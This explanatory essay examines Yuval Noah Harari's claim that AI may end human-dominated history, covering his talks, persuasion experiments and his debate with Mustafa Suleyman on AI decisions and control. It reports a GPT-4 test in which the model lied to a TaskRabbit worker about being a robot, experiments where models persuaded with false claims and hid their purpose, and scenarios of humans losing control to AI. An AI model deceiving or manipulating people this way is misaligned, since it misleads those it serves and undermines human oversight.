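# Yuval Noah Harari's claim that AI may bring "the end of human history"

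## What Harari means by "history" and by its end

In 2023 the historian Yuval Noah Harari said that artificial intelligence (AI) may bring "the end of human history", and explained that he meant the end of the part of history that humans dominate, not of history itself. He made the claim in April at the Frontiers Forum, citing AI's command of language, and again in September at the CogX Festival in London, citing its ability to make decisions.

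Harari teaches history at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, and his profile there lists his original fields as world, medieval and military history. He reached general readers with *Sapiens* (2014 in English), a history of the human species, followed by *Homo Deus*, about the species' future, and *Nexus* (2024), a history of information networks that ends with AI. In *Yuval Harari on how mankind is about to control evolution*, Philps (2015) asked why a specialist in medieval warfare had turned to the history of the whole species. Harari answered that humankind was about to make probably the most important decisions in its history and needed to better understand where it came from.

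### Shared fictions

Both of the 2023 arguments rest on a theory Harari had set out years earlier. He holds that people can cooperate in very large numbers because they believe the same stories, and that many of the things that organise their lives exist only through that belief. His usual examples of these shared fictions include gods, nations, laws, human rights and money, which is the clearest case.

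A banknote is only paper, but a baker accepts it for a loaf because the baker expects the miller to take it for flour, and the miller expects the farmer to take it for grain. It works as money only while people believe that others will accept it. In his April 2023 talk, *AI And The Future Of Humanity*, Harari said that more than 90% of money exists only as electronic information, and that its value comes from the story that bankers, finance ministers and "cryptocurrency gurus" tell about it. *Humankind's Comparative Advantage* (Edwards, 2024), an interview for a magazine of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), quotes him calling money "the most successful story ever told" because everyone believes it. Chimpanzees cooperate only in very small groups, whereas almost all of the world's eight billion people belong to the same trade networks.

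A shared story is only part of the reason people accept a currency. The state also demands taxes in it, courts enforce debts in it, and tax collectors can seize the house of someone who doesn't pay. Harari would presumably reply that states and courts are shared fictions too, which is consistent but makes the theory hard to test. His claim about AI needs only a weaker version of the theory, that money, law and religion consist largely of words and records and stop working when enough people stop believing in them.

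This idea applies to AI in two ways. If shared fictions consist of language, a machine that produces language can produce new ones. If money works through decisions about lending and investing, a machine that makes those decisions controls how money is used. Harari raised both points in the interview with Edwards, where he warned that AI-generated stories could replace human ones and that AI could invent financial devices that people can neither understand nor regulate.

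### The definition of history

Harari (2014) opens *Sapiens* by placing history after physics, chemistry and biology. Physics is the story of matter and energy since the Big Bang, chemistry the story of atoms and molecules, and biology the story of organisms. History is the development of the cultures that *Homo sapiens* began to form about 70,000 years ago. A Cognitive Revolution started it, and an Agricultural Revolution sped it up about 12,000 years ago. The Scientific Revolution, which began 500 years ago, "may well end history and start something completely different". The idea that history could end was on the first page of the book that made Harari famous, nine years before he applied it to AI that can write.

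In April 2023 Harari gave a different definition: "History is the interaction between biology and culture." He used "biology" to mean needs and desires, such as those for food and sex, and "culture" to mean creations such as religions and laws. During a religious fast, for example, what people do at noon depends on both their hunger and the religious calendar that forbids eating.

In *Sapiens*, Harari defines history as the development of human cultures, so history ends by definition if something other than humans makes the culture. His 2023 definition requires only that biology and culture interact, so history could continue even then, though this reading is not certain because he spoke of "our" cultural creations. The wider definition explains how he could write in 2014 that history may end and say in 2023 that he did not mean the end of history, even though his forecast had not become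 milder.

### How the expected cause changed

At the time of *Sapiens*, Harari expected history to end mainly because humans would redesign themselves. ACM Ubiquity's *An Evolutionary Singularity* summarises the three ways he thought design could replace natural selection: biological engineering, cyborg engineering (which joins bodies to machines) and the engineering of inorganic life. The extract from *Homo Deus* that Quartz published lists the same three as paths for "the upgrading of humans into gods". In *History began when humans invented gods, and will end when humans become gods*, a post about his online course, Harari expected the change "within a few centuries or even decades".

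In *Homo Deus*, a Carnegie Council talk named after his book, Harari (2017) said that *Homo sapiens* would very likely disappear within a century or two. He expected at least some people to use technology to turn themselves into something more different from present humans than present humans are from Neanderthals. He did not expect robots to kill the species.

In that talk Harari also gave a second cause, the shift of authority from humans to algorithms, which is much closer to his 2023 argument. Medieval Europeans looked to God for answers. Humanism, the dominant outlook of the last two or three centuries, placed authority in human feelings, so that voters and customers had the final say. Harari said data companies were now offering to know people's feelings better than people did themselves. His example was choosing a book. Amazon already recommended titles, and its Kindle could record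 where a person slowed down or gave up. With a camera that recognises expressions and sensors for heart rate and blood pressure, the company would know the emotional effect of every sentence. It could then advise the person on what to study, whom to date and whom to vote for. No one would have to be forced, because the advice would be better than the person's own judgement.

The premise behind this was that organisms are algorithms. In another 2017 talk, also titled *Homo Deus*, Harari explained the premise with a baboon that sees bananas near a lion. The baboon has to weigh the risk of starving against the risk of being eaten. Its body does the calculation, and the baboon feels the result as courage or fear. If feelings are calculations, an outside system with enough data and computing power could do them better. *A Big History of the Future*, in the Sydney Review of Books, objected that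 Harari passes off his own contestable reading of biology as a finding of "the life sciences". The objection is good, but it weakens the 2017 forecast more than the 2023 claim, which assumes that machines can use language and that people respond to what they read and hear, but requires no theory of what feelings are.

In 2023, the cause Harari expected to end history changed from the redesign of bodies to AI's use of language. *Yuval Noah Harari argues that AI has hacked the operating system of human civilisation*, his essay for *The Economist*, located the threat in AI's new ability to manipulate and generate words, sounds and images. By his definition of history, redesigning bodies would have changed the biological half, while AI that uses language changes the cultural half.

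Harari later explained the shift by saying that AI advances far faster than biotechnology. He was speaking at an event in Tokyo in March 2025, according to Keio University X Dignity Center's *Special Talk Event with Prof. Yuval Noah Harari* (2025), and added that when he wrote *Homo Deus* he had thought AI might surpass humans in hundreds of years and had regarded the matter as "a kind of philosophical speculation". His earlier statements only partly support this explanation, since inorganic life was one of the three paths from the start, and in 2017 he described the transfer of authority to algorithms as already under way. His emphasis on language was newer, and he has kept it. Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*, an account of his talk at Davos in January 2026, reports his argument that AI will take over everything made of words, including laws, books and religions.

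### Fukuyama's end of history

Many readers know the phrase "the end of history" from the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, who used it differently from Harari in his 1989 essay "The End of History?". Fukuyama took from the philosopher Hegel the idea that history is a contest between ways of organising society, and that this contest can end. He thought liberal democracy might be the final form of government. Fascism had been defeated in the Second World War, communism was losing believers, and he saw no alternative in religion or nationalism that seemed able to win over the world. He thought events would continue and there could still be wars, but he expected no new ideology with a serious claim to replace liberalism.

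Fukuyama asked which political idea would win and took for granted that humans would do the thinking, whereas Harari asks who will do it. Either end could happen without the other. Every state could become a liberal democracy while machines drafted its laws, or a new doctrine could defeat liberal democracy with humans still in charge. Harari's phrase "not the end of history" keeps the two ends distinct, but there is no sign that he had Fukuyama in mind. He does not name Fukuyama in the prepared talk, and the definition that follows the phrase covers food, sex, religions and laws but not rival systems of government.

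Fukuyama's later views come close to Harari's. In Walker's interview with him, *Francis Fukuyama — AGI and the Recommencement of History*, he said that history cannot end unless technological development ends, because technology changes which political systems can survive. He thought biotechnology was a more fundamental challenge than AI, since it could alter the human nature on which he believes human rights depend. Harari expected something similar in *Sapiens*. Fukuyama said the main issue with AI was power, specifically whether people will let machines make decisions with large consequences for living human beings. He suspected that they will, though he declined to predict much about AI.

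### Authorship, control and survival

Harari's phrase can cover three different losses, and each needs its own evidence.

Human authorship of culture would end if machines came to make most of the stories, laws, songs and images that people live by. The introduction to the IMF podcast *Yuval Noah Harari on Human Evolution and the AI Revolution* (2024) frames this as the question of what happens when humans "no longer hold the pen". In *'A Turning Point in History'*, the podcast hosts Harris and Raskin similarly present his view that history will go on but may be the story of "alien AI agents" and no longer of people. Harari uses "alien" to describe an intelligence that works differently from human minds.

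Human control of decisions would end if machines decided matters such as who gets a loan or which building an army bombs, and people could no longer overrule them. Harari spoke on this theme in September 2023, calling AI the first tool in history that can make decisions by itself (Fortune, 2023). A future in which humans survive but no longer decide what happens to their societies is called disempowerment.

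Humans could lose authorship without losing control, or the reverse. People in a country might listen to machine-made music and read machine-made novels while humans still ran the parliament and courts. A bank might let a program refuse loans under laws humans wrote, in a currency humans invented. Each loss could also worsen the other, since people base their decisions partly on the stories they believe.

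Harari's claim is about who authors and controls history, not whether humans survive. He does raise extinction at times. According to Keio University X Dignity Center, he said in Tokyo that AI carries risks that bring it to mind. But extinction cannot be what he meant by the end of human-dominated history. His definition of history requires biological creatures whose wants religions and laws can act on. Without humans, history itself would end, and he denied that it would. The claim therefore does not depend on whether AI could kill everyone.

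### What "human-dominated" measures

Germs, weather and wheat have always shaped events, so one could object that humans never dominated history and that AI cannot end a period that never existed. The Black Death killed a third or more of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, and droughts have helped to bring down states. Harari told his audience in Tokyo that for most of history people did not know viruses existed, so they could hardly have controlled what viruses did to them. In the post about his course, he even says that wheat domesticated *Sapiens* and not the other way round.

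Whether the objection succeeds depends on what domination means. It could mean power over the rest of nature, which is how Harari used the idea on StarTalk, a science programme, when he said that humans control the planet "to a large extent" and that lions, elephants and whales now depend on them. By this measure, domination is real but recent and incomplete. Harari puts humans in the middle of the food chain until the last 100,000 years, and he said at the Carnegie Council that they gained control of animals, forests and rivers without understanding the ecological system, which they then pushed to the brink of collapse. This meaning also fits the claim about AI poorly, because humans would keep their power over elephants even if a machine wrote most of the world's songs and scriptures.

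A better measure is who creates culture and makes decisions. Plague killed people, but people wrote the quarantine rules and chose whom to blame. When drought ruined harvests, people composed the prayers for rain. Wheat changed how farmers lived, but only the farmers made decisions. The objection therefore fails, because by this standard humans had no rival until recently, however much climate and disease affected them.

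The same standard separates the loss of a monopoly from the loss of dominance. Humans lost their monopoly on authorship once machines began to write new texts that people read and believed. They lose dominance only if most of the culture that shapes their lives comes from machines. Harari suggested that threshold when he asked about a world in which "perhaps most" stories, laws and policies are not made by humans. For decisions, the equivalent test is whether people still can, and do, overrule the machine when the stakes are high. Neither test gives a precise number. For example, a priest who asks a language model (an AI system that learns from large amounts of text to produce language) for a sermon and reads it out unchanged chose the sermon but did not write it, so it is unclear whether to count it as human or machine culture.

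## The April 2023 talk: AI as a maker of language and culture

Harari gave the talk on 29 April 2023 in Montreux, Switzerland, at a conference about the ecological crisis. "What we are potentially talking about," he told the audience, "is nothing less than the end of human history." He added at once that he meant "just the end of the human-dominated part of what we call history".

*The Economist* had published the sentence in an essay by Harari the day before the talk. "What we are talking about is potentially the end of human history," Harari wrote in *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization*, which the Israeli news site Ynet carries in full. The talk also includes the word "potentially". A MindBlog post of 4 May, *Yuval Harari's vision of the end of human history* (2023), quotes the essay and credits the magazine. The video of the talk came out only on 14 May, so the earliest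 readers had the phrase from the essay.

Harari had made much of the argument a month earlier, in an article warning about AI that he, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin published in the *New York Times* on 24 March 2023. *A.I. is ‘seizing the master key of civilization’* (Mollman, 2023) reported the article's central image, that language is the master key to human institutions, "from banks to temples", and AI is seizing it. Harari used the image again in Montreux. The article opened, however, with the risk to human survival. *Living with Artificial Intelligence, Great read about our future* (Lohre) reproduces this opening, which compares AI to an aeroplane that half its engineers think has a 10% chance of crashing. The comparison came from a survey in which half the AI researchers put the risk of human extinction, or of something similarly permanent, at 10% or more. Harari left the survey out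 of the essay and the talk and based his argument on culture.

### The argument from language

The argument of the talk has five steps.

1. Human institutions depend on shared fictions, and these consist of language, which Harari calls the operating system of every human culture.
2. AI is coming to use language better than the average person. Harari counts images and sounds as language, and he includes skills such as drafting bills and finding weak points in contracts.
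3. Earlier media only spread human work. A printing press cannot write a book, but AI can create new ideas.
4. People always experience reality through culture. Journalists and friends shape their politics, and films and fairy tales shape whom they desire.
5. If AI comes to make most of the culture, people will see the world through the work of a non-human intelligence, and the human-dominated part of history will be over.

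The fifth step makes the large assumption that people would adopt the new ideas a machine creates. Harari expected bots to argue about politics with people who took them for humans, and to learn from long conversations how to change those people's minds. He also expected chatbots to win people's affection and use it to influence them. Finally, people might ask a single AI adviser, which he called an oracle, for everything from the news to what to buy. The oracle would not need to deceive people, since they would go to it by choice.

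Harari thought science fiction had taught people to watch for the wrong signs. In April 2023 he saw no evidence that AI had feelings, and he noted that self-driving cars had been repeatedly delayed, but his argument required neither consciousness nor robots. A chatbot can make someone attached to it without having feelings. His example was Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who lost his job after saying publicly in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Harari thought the claim was probably false and found it more interesting that Lemoine would risk a well-paid job for a program. One engineer's behavior is weak evidence of how hundreds of millions of users would respond. Harari also said that an AI able to persuade people would not need robots to shoot someone, because it could get humans to pull the trigger.

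Harari said little in the talk about machines that make decisions, which became his theme in September. The main exception was social media, where he said "primitive" AI had polarised societies and weakened democracies by choosing which posts people saw. This is an odd example for an argument about language, because humans wrote the posts. If he is right about the harm, AI caused it by choosing posts and didn't need to be able to write.

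In the question session, someone asked whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, might already exist. Harari thought this very unlikely, because the world would not look so chaotic if anyone had it. He said that AGI "is really the end of human history" and that nobody could contain it. He added that AI could threaten the foundations of civilisation without being AGI.

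Harari's answer seems inconsistent with the talk. A few minutes earlier he had said that existing tools might be enough to end human history, but now he attributed the end to AGI, which nobody had built. The two statements are compatible if AGI would certainly end human-dominated history and language models only might. But his reasons also differ. In the talk he was concerned with AI taking over the making of culture, whereas he worried that nobody could control AGI. Even in Montreux, then, he used "the end of human history" to mean humans losing control as well as losing authorship of their culture.

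### The two demands

Harari wanted governments to ban the public release of powerful new AI tools until they were safe. Research could continue, just as laboratories may study a virus without letting it out. In the essay he had asked for an equivalent of the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines. The proposed ban was milder than a letter he had signed that spring. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio and Yuval Noah Harari discuss AI, democracy and the future* (2023) mentions the letter, which asked laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model.

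His other demand was that AI be required to disclose that it is AI. He argued that democracy is a conversation, and that it ends when people cannot tell whether they are talking to a human. A country could adopt this rule without waiting for its rivals, and the rule would not restrict anyone's freedom of speech, because in his view bots have none.

Requiring AI to disclose that it is an AI may do less than Harari hoped. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* reports an experiment in which participants read AI-written messages about public policies. Some saw a label naming an AI as the author, some saw a label naming a human, and some saw no label. On average, the messages moved support for the policies by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Almost everyone who saw the AI label believed it, but the messages persuaded them about as much as they persuaded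 the others. The rule would still have a use that Harari himself pointed to, because people who know they are talking to a bot can stop wasting time trying to change its mind.

### Persuasion

Harari expected AI to change people's political views by getting to know them. Large experiments have since confirmed that it can change their views, but they cast doubt on his explanation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults, across 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation with one of the models, which lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

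The average effect was 9.4 points. Information about the participant added only about 0.4 points. Telling the model to argue from facts and evidence helped more. The effect was 10.6 points with that instruction, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. The facts were often wrong. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time under the facts-and-evidence instruction and 78% under others.

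These experiments also weaken an answer Harari gave in Montreux. When an audience member objected that people could train AI in their basements, he replied that only a few companies and governments had the computing power and money to make powerful systems. Hackenburg and colleagues took a small open model and added a second model that picked the most persuasive of at least twelve possible replies. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as a GPT-4o model from the previous summer.

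*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) later compared AI with skilled humans in four experiments, covering 18,978 text conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points relative to a control conversation, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. The AI answered in under a second with 294 words on average, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead disappeared against debaters who had by then practised against it.

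The number of factual claims in a conversation largely predicted how persuasive it was, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants were poor at noticing which persuaders had made things up. Of the experiments' findings, these come closest to Harari's fear of an illusion that people cannot see through. The experiments give less support to his view that intimacy is the most effective political weapon, although a conversation of about 14 minutes between strangers cannot test an attachment that grows over months.

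When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. Lasting influence would therefore depend on how often people talk with AI.

AI can also change what people do. In one of the four experiments, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked with AI gave about 21 pence more than the control group, while those who had talked with a professional canvasser gave about 7 pence more. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that models persuaded people to sign real British petitions while hiding their purpose.

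In all these experiments, however, humans chose the position and the AI argued for it. If a party's chatbot wins votes for a programme that party members wrote, the programme is still human work. Hackenburg and colleagues think AI persuasion could shift power to whoever can use the best systems, or to the companies that build them and can decide what they argue for. Harari would have good reason to call this a danger to democracy, but it is not a culture made by machines.

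### New ideas

The usual objection to the third step is that AI only recombines what humans have written. Harari partly accepted this in 2023, when he said that AI would largely imitate its human models in the first few years. His favourite counterexample is AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go. He told *El País* that it won in 2016 by inventing a new way to play (Jiménez Barca, 2026, *Yuval Noah Harari*). But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a new strategy is only weak evidence that AI can produce new ideas in general.

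Much stronger evidence came in October 2026, when OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with a version that the proof-checking program Lean can verify. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, improving even slightly on the standard approximate solutions is as hard as exactly solving the hardest problems in a very large class. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed the proof that month in his post "The Mathocalypse". He quoted Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

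Humans posed the problem and decided it was important, but none of them had a proof for the AI to copy. Human mathematicians also combine known methods, so if doing that means the AI had no new ideas, they have none either. Harari was right about what AI can do, but what people will do with its ideas is a separate question. A proof is correct whether or not anyone likes it, and a computer can check it, while a new religion succeeds only if people join.

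### The 2024 election and the advertising industry

Harari asked his audience to imagine the 2024 US presidential race with AI that could mass-produce manifestos, fake news and even scriptures for new cults. In January 2024, an automated phone call that used AI to imitate Joe Biden's voice urged people not to vote in New Hampshire's primary. But there was little evidence of AI fakes on the scale Harari described. In December, Meta reported that AI content had made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around that year's major elections. The figure may be too low, because AI-written text is difficult to recognise.

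Experiments at the time showed that AI could have influenced voters. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), David Rand and colleagues paired 2,306 Americans with chatbots that argued for either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris before the election. The chatbots slightly strengthened the views of people who already agreed and had a larger effect on people who disagreed. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and nobody knows how many voters would have had such a conversation outside an experiment. Harari may simply have been early in describing long political discussions with bots. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI to hold text conversations with the public.

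His forecast about advertising has held up less well. In the essay he had written only that the industry should be terrified. A day later in Montreux he said there was a chance that all of it would collapse "within a very short time", because people would ask an AI what to buy. Google, which he also described as terrified, earned about $238 billion from advertising in 2023 and about $265 billion in 2024, according to its parent company, Alphabet. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, the kind of AI oracle he thought might replace advertising. His prediction that whoever controls the oracles will become extremely powerful does not depend on advertising collapsing.

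### The Econlib reply

In May 2023 Pierre Lemieux published a reply to the essay on Econlib, an economics site. He took seriously the idea that people might fall for bots but thought Harari's remedy was more dangerous. He argued that a state that controlled AI could use it against disobedient citizens, so it would be safer to leave AI free and spread among many people, companies and governments. Harari had argued in the talk that unregulated AI would cause chaos, which dictatorships can contain more easily than democracies can. His only evidence for this was social media. Lemieux's criticism hardly applies to Harari's disclosure rule, which gives a government little to abuse. It applies more to the ban on releases, because officials would decide when the public may use the strongest tools.

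Lemieux also expected AI to advance slowly. He pointed out that the human mind and human culture had developed together over a few hundred thousand years, that training GPT-4 may have cost $100 million, and that costs were rising faster than intelligence. He doubted that an artificial mind would ever say "I think, therefore I am" except by plagiarising Descartes. Less than three and a half years later, AI proved the Unique Games Conjecture. If his remark about Descartes was about consciousness, it does not address Harari's argument, which does not require AI to be conscious.

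An Econlib reader made a better objection in the comments: "Attention is scarce, not text." People already write more about politics than anyone can read, and a bot has no obvious way to make a stranger listen. The reader also doubted that AI would argue better than humans, which the later experiments contradict, but the evidence supports the point about attention. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are, and that conversations as long as those in their study would be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey.

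Harari's best answer to the objection about attention is his example of AI as an oracle that people consult. A person who asks a chatbot a question is already paying attention, and hundreds of millions of people talk with chatbots every week. The objection, though strong against armies of propaganda bots, is therefore weak against assistants that people choose to consult.

### The Davos talk of January 2026

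Harari made the argument again at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. This time he said that AI will take over everything made of words, without the "potentially" he had used in 2023.

This time he answered the objection that AI is only "glorified autocomplete", a program that predicts the next word. He asked his listeners to watch their own thoughts and say where the next word came from. Most people probably can't, but this shows only that they don't know how they think, not that they think as language models do. The mathematical proof that came nine months later is a better answer to the objection.

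In Montreux, Harari had mentioned AI's lack of feelings mainly to warn that it gave people no protection. At Davos he also said that humans' place in the world would depend on the value they gave to feelings and to wisdom that words cannot express. His host suggested that people might go on valuing human authors, just as they still enjoy watching athletes whom machines can outperform. Harari asked in return whether anyone would follow a human financial adviser with a moving life story if an AI gave better advice. That is a good reply about investment, but it is less convincing about novels or prayer, where many people care who is speaking.

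Harari's largest addition was political. He compared AIs to millions of immigrants who need no visas, and said they would take jobs, change every country's culture and probably be loyal to a company or government in the United States or China. He asked the leaders present whether their countries would recognise AIs as legal persons.

Harari's own question points to a gap in the claim that AI will take over everything made of words. A law is made of words, but people have to obey it because a parliament passed it. An AI that writes better than any legislator would greatly influence the text, but it would have authority only if people gave it some, either by making it a legal person or by passing whatever it wrote without reading it.

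## The September 2023 debate with Mustafa Suleyman: AI as a maker of decisions

On 11 September 2023 *The Economist* filmed a debate in London between Harari and Mustafa Suleyman, who had co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now ran another, Inflection AI. Suleyman had just published *The Coming Wave*, a book about the dangers of the technology he was building. Zanny Minton Beddoes, the magazine's editor-in-chief, moderated; she and Suleyman both sat on *The Economist*'s board. Harari's channel released the full recording on 17 September as *Mustafa Suleyman & Yuval Noah Harari* (2023), and the language-learning site VoiceTube carries its subtitles.

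Beddoes asked Suleyman what the world would look like in 2028. He expected the leading companies to train models more than 1,000 times larger than GPT-4, and said that each tenfold increase in computing power tended to bring new capabilities. The next would be planning, so that AI could carry out a series of actions over time instead of producing a single piece of text. He proposed a test in which an AI gets $100,000 and three months to research a market, design a product, find a manufacturer, negotiate the price, have the goods shipped and collect the revenue. He thought AI would probably do most of this, but not all, by itself within five years.

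Harari replied that he came from outside the industry and could not judge how likely this was. But to a historian, he said, "this is the end of human history". As in April, he limited the phrase to human-dominated history, and he added, "History will continue with somebody else in control."

Harari left out the "potentially" he had used in April, but he was describing what would follow if Suleyman's forecast was right. He also overstated that forecast. Suleyman had described an AI that could do most of a business project, and Harari took this to mean a technology that makes decisions and creates ideas independently. An AI that negotiates with a factory makes many decisions, but a person gave it the money and the goal. Suleyman soon objected that such tools are not autonomous by default, because engineers choose which capabilities to build, though he had himself predicted that AI would do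 most of the project "autonomously".

Harari repeated the claim the next day at the CogX Festival. Taylor (2023), in *‘Sapiens’ author says AI is an alien threat*, quotes him as saying, "Potentially we are talking about the end of human history", by which he meant the end of the period that humans dominate. He combined this with his argument from language, predicting that AI would very likely absorb all of human culture within a few years and start producing a new one. He also contrasted AI with the atom bomb, which could not decide to destroy Hiroshima. In the debate, he had said President Truman made that decision. Besides the rule he had already proposed against bots posing as people, he now wanted a tax on major AI investments to pay for regulation.

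### The argument from decisions

The London argument has three steps.

1. Every earlier technology, from the stone knife to the nuclear bomb, needed a human to decide how to use it.
2. AI can make decisions and invent things by itself.
3. AI can therefore take power away from people.

Next Big Idea Club's *UNSTOPPABLE US* lists the conclusion among the topics of an interview with Harari, worded as a claim that AI is the first technology able to do this. The conclusion does not follow from the first two steps. A chess program decides every move it makes but has no power over anyone. A decision has authority when other people treat it as binding, so the argument also needs the premise that people will hand authority to AI or lose it in some other way.

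Hiroshima illustrates the difference. The physicists who built the bomb understood it better than Truman did, and 70 of them signed a petition asking him not to use it until he had publicly offered Japan terms of surrender. Truman's decision counted because he was president and the armed forces obeyed him. A decision can also be passive. General Leslie Groves, who directed the bomb project, later wrote that Truman had essentially decided not to interfere with existing plans. A leader who lets a machine's plan go ahead would be making the same kind of decision.

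In November 2026 the heads of the AI companies were arguing about this premise. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) described a dispute over whether people should willingly step aside for AI. *AI Leaders Debate Whether Humans Can Keep Control of Society's Future* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported more agreement. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Alexandr Wang of Meta and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all thought humans should keep authority over society's future, but they differed on whether people might surrender it or become unable to exercise it.

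Harari's main example in the debate was about people becoming unable to exercise authority. The financial crisis of 2007–08 began with credit products that very few people understood, so nobody regulated them properly. He imagined an AI inventing financial devices too complex for any human to understand. The devices would make billions of dollars and then bring down the world economy, while presidents and finance ministers had no idea what was happening. In 2008, however, governments that had not understood the system well enough to see the crisis coming still had the authority to nationalise banks and guarantee deposits. They would lose that authority if they had no choice but to do whatever the AI advised.

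### Where a machine's decision ends

Suppose a bank uses an AI system to assess loan applications. The system estimates that an applicant has a 6% chance of failing to repay, and it sends a refusal because the bank's limit is 5%. It learned from past loans how much weight to give each fact about the applicant, and perhaps no employee can explain the estimate. But people at the bank set the limit and chose to let the system apply it. If the bank does lend, it can collect the debt because a court will enforce the contract. The system produced an estimate and a letter, and the letter matters only because of institutions such as the bank and the courts.

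Authority passes to an AI system when people stop overruling it. A bank still makes its own lending decisions if a loan officer reviews the system's refusals and reverses some of them, but not if the officer signs every refusal unread. The shift would go further if the system also set the limit and designed the loans, and if the regulator relied on a similar system to check them. People might then be unable to tell a good refusal from a bad one.

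European law already takes account of this. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates scores for lenders. It held that calculating a score counts as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. EU law restricts such decisions and in many cases gives people the right to have a human intervene. The court therefore looked at how lenders use the score, not only at who formally refuses the loan. Its ruling shows that institutions can take authority back from a machine, as long as lenders obey the court.

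### Thermostats, trading programs and toasters

Taken literally, Harari's claim that AI is the first tool that can make decisions by itself is wrong. A thermostat decides when to turn on the heating, and programs were trading shares long before 2023. In August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, a US brokerage, sent millions of orders to the market that nobody had approved. The firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes and had to honour most of the trades.

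Harari replies that automation is not agency. In interviews about *Nexus*, he said that a coffee machine that makes an espresso when someone presses a button is following its maker's instructions, while one that studies its owner, offers an espresso before anyone asks and then invents a new drink is an agent. This distinction is useful, but it doesn't make the AI of 2023 the first agent. Social media algorithms had been learning what to show people for years, and Harari himself blames them for polarising societies. He would do better to say that machines have long made decisions within narrow limits, and those limits are now widening fast. That claim is less dramatic but supports his worry just as well. Knight Capital's software wasn't intelligent, but it could ruin the firm because the firm had given it access to the market.

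In his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World", the investor Marc Andreessen rejected the idea that AI is an agent. He described AI as mathematics and code that people build, own and control. In his view, it has no goals or desires because it is not alive, and it is no more likely to come to life than a toaster.

Harari discusses the essay at the start of *Nexus* as an example of excessive optimism. He answers the toaster argument by saying that intelligence does not require consciousness. A system can reach a goal people give it in a way nobody intended. His main example is Facebook in Myanmar in 2016 and 2017. The company wanted people to spend more time on its platform, and its algorithms learned that outrage kept users there. The algorithms then promoted hateful posts about the Rohingya minority, though no engineer had programmed them to do so.

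He also cites a test of GPT-4 before its release. The model needed to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. It asked a worker on the website TaskRabbit for help and, when the worker asked whether it was a robot, claimed to have a vision impairment. This is weaker evidence of independent action than it sounds, because the researchers had suggested TaskRabbit and carried out the model's instructions.

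The Myanmar case shows that a system without desires can choose harmful means. But it also supports Andreessen's point about ownership. The algorithms served Facebook's goal, and Facebook could have changed them. Power over what people read had moved to a company, not to a machine. Digital Watch reports that Harari told Davos in January 2026 that AI is an agent, not merely a tool, but an agent can still work for someone.

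### Suleyman's limits

Harari asked the audience to imagine that a fleet of highly intelligent aliens would reach Earth in five years, perhaps with a cure for cancer. Suleyman called the comparison with AI unhelpful because aliens have agency by default, whereas AI would consist of tools for narrow settings. Harari answered that AI at least had the potential for agency, unlike the printing press or the atom bomb. He asked how anyone could stop something more intelligent than themselves from developing agency.

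Yet Suleyman wanted to restrict the abilities that Harari feared. He called autonomy "a pretty dangerous set of methods". He was equally worried about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI sets its own goals, acquires resources and rewrites its own code. He argued that companies should need a licence to experiment with either, and expect audits and independent oversight. He also wanted to keep AI out of election campaigning and to ban digital impersonation.

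On enforcement, Suleyman thought voluntary agreements between companies were the right first step, though he admitted they might not reassure anyone. He praised the European Union's draft AI Act for setting rules according to risk. He also proposed an international panel, modelled on the one that assesses climate science, to establish what AI can do. He said Inflection would give trusted independent experts complete access. Such a promise can guarantee little, as he and most of the company's staff left for Microsoft six months later.

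Beddoes raised two problems that Suleyman could not fully solve. The first was that anyone could download open-source models, which he thought were only a year or 18 months behind the best. He expected people to be experimenting with powerful AI in their garages within 30 years. The second was that rival countries might refuse to accept limits. Suleyman said the West should hold to its own values and not take a risk just because others did. Harari agreed, at least about a ban on bots that pose as people, but he thought containing AI would be almost impossible during an arms race. He preferred well-funded new institutions to rigid rules, because most governments seemed "quite clueless".

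### The five-year forecast

The five years end in September 2028, and so far Suleyman's forecast of AI's abilities looks plausible. In "Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" (March 2025), the evaluation organisation METR tested AI models on tasks that were mostly in software. The best model had a 50% success rate on tasks that would take a skilled human about one hour. The length of task that AI could complete at that rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every four months more recently. AI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October 2026 gives no sign that progress has slowed since.

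Three months of full-time work is roughly 500 hours, which is about nine doublings from one hour. At the faster rate, AI would reach that length around March 2028. This is only a rough comparison with Suleyman's test, because running a business also involves waiting for other people and making judgements that can't be checked against an answer key.

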